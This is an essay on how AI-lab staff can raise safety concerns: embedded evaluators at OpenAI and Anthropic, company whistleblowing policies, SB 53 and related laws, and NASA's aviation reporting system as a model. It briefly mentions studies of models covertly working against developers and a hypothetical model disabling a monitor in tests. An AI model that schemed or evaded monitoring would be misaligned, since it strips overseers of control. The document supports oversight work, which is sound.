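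The team consists of six METR employees with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. METR's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

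These terms would suit a published count of staff opinion, since a sentence such as "four of the ten researchers we interviewed thought the risk rating was too low" would not fall under any of the three examples. However, Anthropic had a broader right to redact non-public information from the November assessment, and could have removed such a sentence. METR found some of the redactions in that assessment hard even to describe without revealing something sensitive.

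Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This should reassure anyone who saw what happened to Korbak, but the reported terms include no promise that managers will not learn who said what. Employees don't usually owe each other confidentiality, so a remark to a colleague can easily reach a manager. The METR team also uses laptops and tools that Anthropic provides. Messages sent through them presumably pass through Anthropic's systems, and an employee would want to know who can read them.

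Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can be asked to leave, unlike a bank's regulator.

### OpenAI's terms for four evaluators

OpenAI had started to set out its own expectations in September, when it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the findings become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers, but it also gives managers time to work out who supplied the finding before anyone outside has seen it.

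The program itself arrived on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four evaluators have quite different tasks.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
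| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the company's monitoring | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's September pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access in its own pilot as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

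Transluce's staff have six weeks on site, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each evaluator and decides any request for more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious limit because unreleased models were the main worry of the employees who spoke to Axios in November.

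The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. This could let an unwelcome judgment reach the board without management's redactions. But Transluce's published terms do not mention conversations with staff or whether managers would learn who said what.

The pilots are also shorter than the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had proposed in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, its paper, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Employees are unlikely to confide in an outside evaluator who will leave after six weeks.

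### Talking to Apollo inside OpenAI

Apollo has published the most about how conversations with OpenAI's staff work, and its terms offer employees little confidentiality. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reported. An employee who is not on the list therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out and presumably learning her name. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list. Apollo can hear from more people this way, but OpenAI still learns who they are.

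According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot use information from discussions with employees in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be mistaken, and a formal statement from OpenAI lets readers hold the company responsible if it is false. On factual matters such as whether a monitor was running on a certain date, an attestation may be better evidence than an unnamed employee's recollection.

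The rule works badly for risk judgments. Suppose seven of 12 employees tell Apollo they expect the monitors to miss a determined attempt at subversion. Apollo can test the monitors, but it cannot independently establish what the 12 employees believe. By its own description of the rule, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation to publish even an anonymous count.

A request for attestation can also expose the speaker. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only two of the approved employees knew, a manager has a 50% chance of guessing the source. Using the original illustrative figures, the expected cost to each employee is $200,000, half the cost of speaking by name. Apollo could reduce the danger by asking for several attestations at once or by finding the same fact in documents first. The terms reported so far do not cover whether OpenAI may ask Apollo who its source was.

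Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who reads old Slack discussions can learn what employees thought without anyone having to come forward, though employees who knew that outsiders were reading might write more carefully.

OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Korbak was not persuaded and wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get employee-level access. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

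### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, argued that evaluators need the same level of access as employees. It said that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and norms, which outsiders cannot observe by testing the model. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) added that the organization considered the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI.

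Apollo accepted the pilot even though it had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Six evaluators were to spend four months at OpenAI. By early December, the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training."

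Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the decision while talks were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. Chen's word "initial" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI will widen the scope, and the talks had not ended by December 5.

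A narrow scope also makes it harder for Apollo to protect its sources. If Apollo studies only one part of one model's training, nearly everything it learns in conversation will come from the few people who worked on that part, and their managers will know who they are. An evaluator with access to the whole company might instead hear the same concern from dozens of people on different teams.

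## Whistleblowing channels at AI companies and the laws behind them

An OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can still report a concern through the company's own channels or write to a regulator. Most of these routes are new, and they were designed mainly for reporting wrongdoing. An engineer who objects to a lawful release can use some of them, but her protection depends on details such as her job and whom she tells.

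### The Right to Warn letter

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for four commitments. The 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism and to let staff criticize openly if they protected trade secrets. They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. They accepted that staff should try this process, once it existed, before going public. If it failed, they wanted companies not to punish anyone who then disclosed confidential information about risks.

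They objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Seven of the 13 gave their names, but only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at either company. All four current OpenAI employees signed as "Anonymous." The organizers presumably knew who they were. If so, the signature list was a small example of confidential attribution, because readers learned that four people inside OpenAI held this view without learning their names.

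The signatories asked for a different process, which would deliver anonymous messages privately, without the public hearing of them. Their request was still reasonable, because they had little reason to trust anyone with a list of names.

Much of the distrust came from OpenAI's exit agreements. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign would have barred him for life from criticizing the company. They credit media coverage, not the law, with making OpenAI back down.

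In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures, Transformer reported. Anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, five senators then asked the company to describe its whistleblower channels and "to whom those channels report."

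OpenAI responded to the June letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline, then about two months old, let staff hide their names, but OpenAI ran it and decided who else would hear of a concern, so staff did not get the independent recipient they had asked for.

### What OpenAI does with a safety concern

An OpenAI engineer who thinks the company's next release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster could report that concern under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), even if the release breaks no law or company rule. The policy covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and its examples include "emerging risk from new model capabilities."

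OpenAI prefers that employees raise risk concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Employees can stay anonymous on the line and still receive replies from the team, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would reveal who they are. If an employee gives their name, OpenAI shares it with a limited number of people who need to know.

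Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision the appropriate people have already considered.

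This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement, but it checks only how the decision was made, and the engineer may object that a properly made decision is still too dangerous. OpenAI asks employees to consider whether a decision had good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." If executives heard her argument, debated it and chose to release anyway, Compliance could close the review without the board learning of the 10%.

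AIWI found no way in the policy for employees to appeal an outcome or go directly to the board committee. It also noted that only the European Union appendix requires OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before sharing information that could identify her. AIWI still considered the new policy a substantial improvement on the 2024 version, partly because it created a separate category for safety concerns.

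OpenAI's policy is less helpful to an employee who prefers to talk to an evaluator such as METR. It promises that staff are always free to report to outside authorities, but all of its examples are government bodies, which METR is not. The policy also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The three dismissals in the autumn give employees good reason to read both passages closely.

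### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, which runs such systems for many employers. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's behavior.

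The arrangement is awkward for complaints about a Risk Report, because an employee who thinks the report broke the scaling policy would be writing to one of the two people who approved the report, unless she accuses him personally. The engineer cannot use the channel to report her 10% estimate if the release complies with the policy.

Anthropic committed to monitoring the channel and to internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy. AIWI describes this as a first among frontier AI companies and notes that the policy seems to let research partners and evaluation organizations use the channel, which could give METR's staff a way to report breaches they come across.

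Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to examine. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, the company said that Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies cover whistleblowing. It said these extend to credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, so the engineer could apparently report her estimate. But the code of conduct is the only one of these documents it pointed to in public, and outsiders cannot tell from the survey how the company would pass on such a concern or when directors would see it.

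In their survey answers, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that they allow anonymous reports and also make confidentiality commitments to people who report under their own names. Google DeepMind chose the answer that mentioned only anonymous reporting with technical protections. A custodian depends on the confidentiality commitment missing from that answer, since an anonymous hotline doesn't help someone who wants one trusted person to know who she is.

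Google DeepMind also told the institute that its contracts restrict only public disclosure and that staff may speak internally or to regulators. In November 2026, some of its British researchers began protesting against this restriction. Their contracts forbid them to criticize the company, even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that two researchers had resigned in October over Google's military work, and that colleagues then checked their own contracts for the same clause.

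*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google told the Post that it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave. The company has begun removing it from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate ..."

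The clause that headlines called a nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to disparage, which is broader in one important respect. A nondisclosure agreement protects secrets, but a non-disparagement clause could cover a criticism such as "I think this release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster" even if every fact behind it were public. Google could easily fix this by releasing current and former staff from the clause in writing. An assurance to a newspaper is less reliable, because later management could change its mind.

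### California's SB 53

Companies can rewrite their policies, so an employee would prefer rights she can enforce in court. The table shows what the main laws provide and includes one pending US bill.

| Route | Who may receive the report | Who learns the name | What the board must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal process | The company | Nobody | The report and the company's response, at least quarterly |
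| SB 53, outside report | California's attorney general or a federal authority | The authority, if the employee gives it | Nothing |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | The company or a public authority | Authorized staff | Nothing |
| Tip to the SEC through a lawyer | The SEC | The lawyer | Nothing |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | A supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Whoever receives the report | Nothing |

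Of these laws, only California's is both in force and written for frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identified whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency about three months before the governor signed SB 53. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

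To send the monthly updates, the company must be able to write back to a reporter it cannot name. In practice, the reporter is therefore pseudonymous and could answer follow-up questions. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing, although the company may do both.

The engineer can use this channel without alleging a crime if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A 10% chance of a disaster on that scale would probably count as material.

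The law also forbids retaliation for reports to a manager, to a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate, to the state attorney general or to a federal authority. For these reports she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses the danger, which is a slightly higher standard. A number alone probably would not meet it. She would have information about a specific danger if she could show that the model disabled a monitor in four of 50 tests and explain how the same behavior could cause deaths after release. If her 10% reflects a general sense that the company understands its models poorly, she may be just as right, but she would have much less evidence to show a court.

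Her protection also depends on her duties, because SB 53 covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the team that tests for dangerous behavior is almost certainly covered. An engineer who speeds up training may not be, even if she noticed the problem. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, but she isn't alleging one. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility. AIWI reads OpenAI's policy as opening the anonymous channel to everyone, but a company's policy does not extend SB 53's protections to employees the law doesn't cover.

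The disaster must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The engineer might instead fear that the model will gradually persuade millions of people to trust it with decisions it makes badly. The total harm could be enormous, but it would be difficult to fit into any of these categories or to trace to a single incident.

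SB 53's ban on retaliation does not cover disclosures to the public, a journalist or an evaluator such as METR. If the engineer gave METR her 10% estimate for a published tally of staff opinion, the law would not protect her answer, though the same statement in an email to her manager might be protected.

A judgment about risk may also be reportable as evidence that a company made a misleading statement. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees in covered roles may report violations. If a company publicly called a risk "very low" after most of its own testers had privately said 10%, one of those testers could have grounds for a report. But the prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company that had weighed the testers' views and rejected them would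 rely on that exemption. The tester would also have to accuse the colleagues who wrote the company's report of misleading the public, which is much more hostile than giving an opinion about a model.

If the company retaliates, SB 53 gives her a good position in court. She has to show that her protected report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This helps when outsiders can't tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this problem with OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination.

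Anonymity can make such a case harder to win. If nobody knew the engineer wrote the report, the company can say it couldn't have punished her for it. She may be able to show that a manager guessed, but first she has to prove that she was the author. A custodian with a dated record of her statement could settle whether she wrote the report, but not whether the manager knew.

From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed, without compromising any employee's confidentiality. When employees have given the office their names, this arrangement is close to confidential attribution, with the attorney general as custodian. However, the annual report will be a poor guide to staff opinion because it will cover only people alarmed enough to contact the state. If six employees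 report a danger, readers will not know how many colleagues saw the same evidence and were not worried.

### European law and the SEC

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, protects people in any industry who report potential breaches of EU law. Its confidentiality rule is stricter than most company promises. As OpenAI describes the rule in its European appendix, the company may not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorized personnel without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. OpenAI will warn her before disclosing anything, where the law allows.

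The rule also covers information from which someone could deduce her identity. So a compliance officer could not just delete the engineer's name and forward her description of a test to her manager if three people had run the test and the manager knew which of them was unhappy.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the protection of the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. In November 2025, the EU also opened a secure tool for reports about AI companies, according to Transformer. But an engineer who accepts that a release is lawful has no breach to report, so the Directive's confidentiality rule would not apply to her opinion of it.

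She is better protected if she is unsure whether the release is lawful. OpenAI's appendix protects good-faith reports of potential breaches even when the meaning of the law is uncertain. If, for example, she reasonably thinks the company has not done enough to reduce a risk that the AI Act obliges it to reduce, she could report that failure and include the 10% as part of her evidence. European law may even protect her if she goes public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when a company or authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public interest is imminent. In practice, these rules favor employees who can describe their fears as legal problems.

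The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but a tipster who wants to stay anonymous and remain eligible for a reward must act through a lawyer. The lawyer keeps the tipster's name from the SEC at least until the agency is ready to pay. Unlike a company's compliance team, the lawyer works for the tipster. The lawyer can also relay the SEC's questions and the tipster's answers without revealing who she is.

The SEC, however, enforces securities law, so it has little reason to care about a 10% chance of disaster unless the company told investors something different. Federal law may also protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer who thinks executives have been honest about a terrible gamble has no such fraud or violation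 to report.

The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, do not protect people who report only internally and not to the SEC. An employee who follows her company's advice to raise concerns internally first may therefore lack that protection until she also contacts the SEC.

### The pending US bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove several of these obstacles. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties, and it has no threshold of 50 casualties or list of qualifying disasters. It would protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The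 Institute for Law & AI considers this the bill's most important feature because employees would not have to identify a law that was broken.

The phrase about responding appropriately could cause trouble, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend deleting it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, while the bill does not define an adequate response. In the engineer's case, the company might say that it discussed her estimate for a week, added a monitor and then went ahead. That response could be appropriate for a 1% risk but reckless for a 10% risk, so the legal question depends on the disputed estimate.

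The objection is a good one, but the bill's wording protects employees more than the objection implies. The bill covers people who report conduct that they "reasonably believe" is a violation. The engineer would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that a reasonable person with her information could think so. She would still be taking a risk, because nobody knows how courts would read the untested phrase, and the first employees to rely on it would suffer if courts read it narrowly.

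A successful claimant would get her job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The bill doesn't mention equity, but Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. Senior staff may hold shares worth far more than their salaries, so doubling the back pay could leave most of their loss uncovered.

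The bill would probably also not protect an outside evaluator, such as a METR researcher, against a company whose model she finds to be dangerous during testing, because she is neither its employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends also covering employees who report that a company broke its own safety rules. Neither change would protect someone who gives a judgment to METR or to the public, because the bill covers only reports to the authorities, Congress and people inside the company with the power to act.

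The Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed this as the last action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues called the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment was still pending when they wrote in August. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

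### Do internal hotlines work?

In the best-known large study of internal hotlines, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used records from NAVEX, the vendor that Anthropic uses, for a large sample of listed US companies. Companies whose systems received more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements later. A company with more reports is therefore not necessarily run worse than one with few or none.

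This was not an experiment, and having managers who listen well might explain why a company has both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The study also used lawsuits as its outcome, and these follow harm that has already happened and can be blamed on the company. It therefore cannot show whether a hotline would help directors act on a warning about something that has never happened before.

Employees who report internally may fare worse than their employers. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first raised their concerns internally, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures applied to the same group of whistleblowers, those who went to the company first would have been more than six times as likely to suffer retaliation. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, they would include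 95 of the 750 who reported internally first (about 13%) and five of the other 250 (2%).

The true ratio could be quite different, because the 75% describes people who succeeded at the SEC and the 95% describes people who suffered retaliation. The direction still makes sense, because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

Many AI employees don't trust internal channels or don't know how they work, according to interviews AIWI described in *Call on AI Companies* (2025). One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another knew little about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking, which is reasonable because asking how to report a concern reveals that the employee may have one. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their policies and did not say how many people it had interviewed, so the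 quotations don't show how common these fears are.

A hotline's promise of anonymity also has to hold against the most powerful person in the company, which it did not at Barclays. After the British bank received an anonymous letter in 2016 that raised concerns about a senior recruit, its chief executive, Jes Staley, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author. British regulators fined him personally in 2018, but he kept his job.

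Barclays already had a whistleblowing policy, but the people asked to unmask the whistleblower worked for Jes Staley, the chief executive who wanted the name. An AI company's compliance officers and security engineers also work for its executives, and some of them can search the company's messages and access logs. British regulators could punish Staley personally. SB 53 allows employees to sue their company for retaliation, but it includes no personal fine for an executive who tries to identify an anonymous reporter.

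OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 version grew from three pages to 13, but its main text contains no such sentence. OpenAI now says it cannot access the metadata, which, if true, is a stronger safeguard than a rule. But an executive doesn't need metadata to recognize a test that only three people ran, and the old rule would have forbidden him to ask which of them wrote the anonymous report.

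## The Aviation Safety Reporting System

At Barclays, the people asked to unmask an anonymous author worked for the executive who wanted the name. American aviation had a similar problem in 1975 and dealt with it by sending reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers report their mistakes and near misses by name through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA normally sees a report only after NASA has removed everything that might identify the people in it.

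### Why the FAA handed its program to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

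The FAA started its own reporting program in May 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who filed them and offered a limited waiver of discipline. Pilots and others had misgivings anyway, because the agency collecting the reports also punished violations. William Reynard, who later directed ASRS, describes this in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* and mentions no case in which the FAA broke its promise.

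The FAA asked NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots, to receive the reports and remove the names. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. NASA also benefited because its researchers wanted data on human error.

NASA's independence is limited because the FAA agreed to fund the program. When NASA invited public comments on the program in 2025, some people worried about cuts, but Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* relays an assurance that the review was routine.

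### One report, from the cockpit to the database

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once clipped the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguish "you are cleared" from "remain clear." Nothing dramatic happened, and he reported it to NASA, as he recounts in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*

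A pilot currently files a report by filling in a form online or on paper. He describes the event in his own words and puts his name and contact details in a section called the identification strip. To qualify for the waiver of penalties, he must file within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he became aware or should have become aware of it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, the staff can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization with the authority to act.

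An analyst may also telephone the reporter. In Accascina's case, she might ask whether he had repeated the instruction back to the controller, which would have given the controller a chance to correct him. She could not ask this if the report were an unsigned letter. Even with a signed report, however, she could not ask the controller for his version because, according to Reynard, the program's mandate forbids analysts to contact other people to verify or refute a report.

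NASA then sends the identification strip back to the pilot with a date stamp and keeps no copy. It removes aircraft numbers and the names of people and companies, and destroys the original report. Some reports go into a searchable public database. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, has put the share at about 7%.

NASA keeps the pilot's name only for the short time it takes to process a report. After that, the report is anonymous even to NASA, but the pilot has a receipt. A similar receipt could help an AI employee who sues for retaliation and has to prove that she reported a danger, and nobody else would have to keep her name.

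### What the pilot gains

A pilot who files a report gets two kinds of protection. The first is use immunity. Since 1979, a federal regulation has barred the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. The FAA can still act on information from other sources, such as a controller who saw the aircraft on radar.

If that happens, the pilot can show his receipt and ask for the other protection, transactional immunity. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his license. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), he must have filed on time and broken the rule inadvertently, and the FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years. The case also must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that he is unqualified. AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007)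 explains that he can file as many reports as he likes but use this immunity only once in five years.

| What the report describes | Does NASA pass on the name? | Can the FAA use the report? | Can the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation | No | No | Yes, on the conditions above |
| Deliberate violation, not a crime | No | No | No |
| Accident | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crime | Yes | Yes | No |

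The exclusions for accidents and crimes are strict. NASA sends such reports, with the name attached, to the FAA and to either the National Transportation Safety Board, for accidents, or the Justice Department, for crimes. Reynard writes that his staff told the people who had filed the reports when this happened.

The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the program. He could imagine a successful system without transactional immunity, but not one without use immunity.

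In the cost model, removing the name lowers the chance that a reporter is identified, and the waiver lowers the chance that an identified reporter is punished. Only the first carries over easily to AI companies. The FAA can waive a penalty because it imposes the penalty. An AI researcher who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous faces no such penalty, and the person she fears is her manager. The FAA's waiver doesn't bind a pilot's employer either, so a pilot who fears his employer also depends on NASA to keep his name confidential.

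### Fifty years of reports

According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts in its first quarter. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the alerts, and action was under way on 70. By April 2026, the totals had passed 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Just over half of those came from airline and air taxi pilots.

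According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA returns the identification strips to the people who filed the reports, so a break-in would expose few names.

Some of the resulting changes are small and easy to trace. In 2023, after an ASRS notice, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake a closed area for an active one. The FAA said it would correct charts that gave conflicting directions for a holding pattern. NASA could not order either change, because it has no authority to fix the problems it finds.

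The program's part in larger reforms is harder to establish. The best-known example is the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from non-essential activities and conversation during critical phases of flight. NBAA (2012) quoted Linda Connell, then the program's director, as saying the rule "came out of reports" sent to ASRS. NASA, in its anniversary account, credits the program only with "considerable" input, which seems the safer claim.

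Nobody knows how many accidents the program has prevented. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that ASRS had saved lives, but acknowledged that "it is impossible to document a non-event." Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those decades, so a falling accident rate does not measure the program's effect.

The reports also can't show how common a danger is. Suppose NASA receives 500 reports in a year of pilots taking a wrong turn on a taxiway. If pilots report one wrong turn in five, there were 2,500, but if they report one in 50, there were 25,000. A rise in reports might mean that pilots are taking more wrong turns or just that they are more willing to admit them. The 39% fall in total reports between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, doesn't mean that flying became 39% safer.

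The waiver also biases the reports, because it gives pilots who may have broken a rule a reason to file that pilots who only saw something odd don't have. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to minimize their culpability, though it says this is becoming less common. It also warns that honest reporters make mistakes. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. For these reasons, the FAA advises against using the reports to work out distributions or trends and recommends using them to spot hazards that deserve further study.

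A voluntary channel for AI staff could likewise reveal a danger that management had missed, but finding out how many researchers were worried about it would require asking all of them.

### Why forecasts are harder

Accascina reported a past event. NASA did not check his account, but a recording of the radio traffic could have confirmed it, and another pilot on the same frequency might have described the same confusion. A researcher's 10% forecast is about something that has not happened, so no recording can confirm it.

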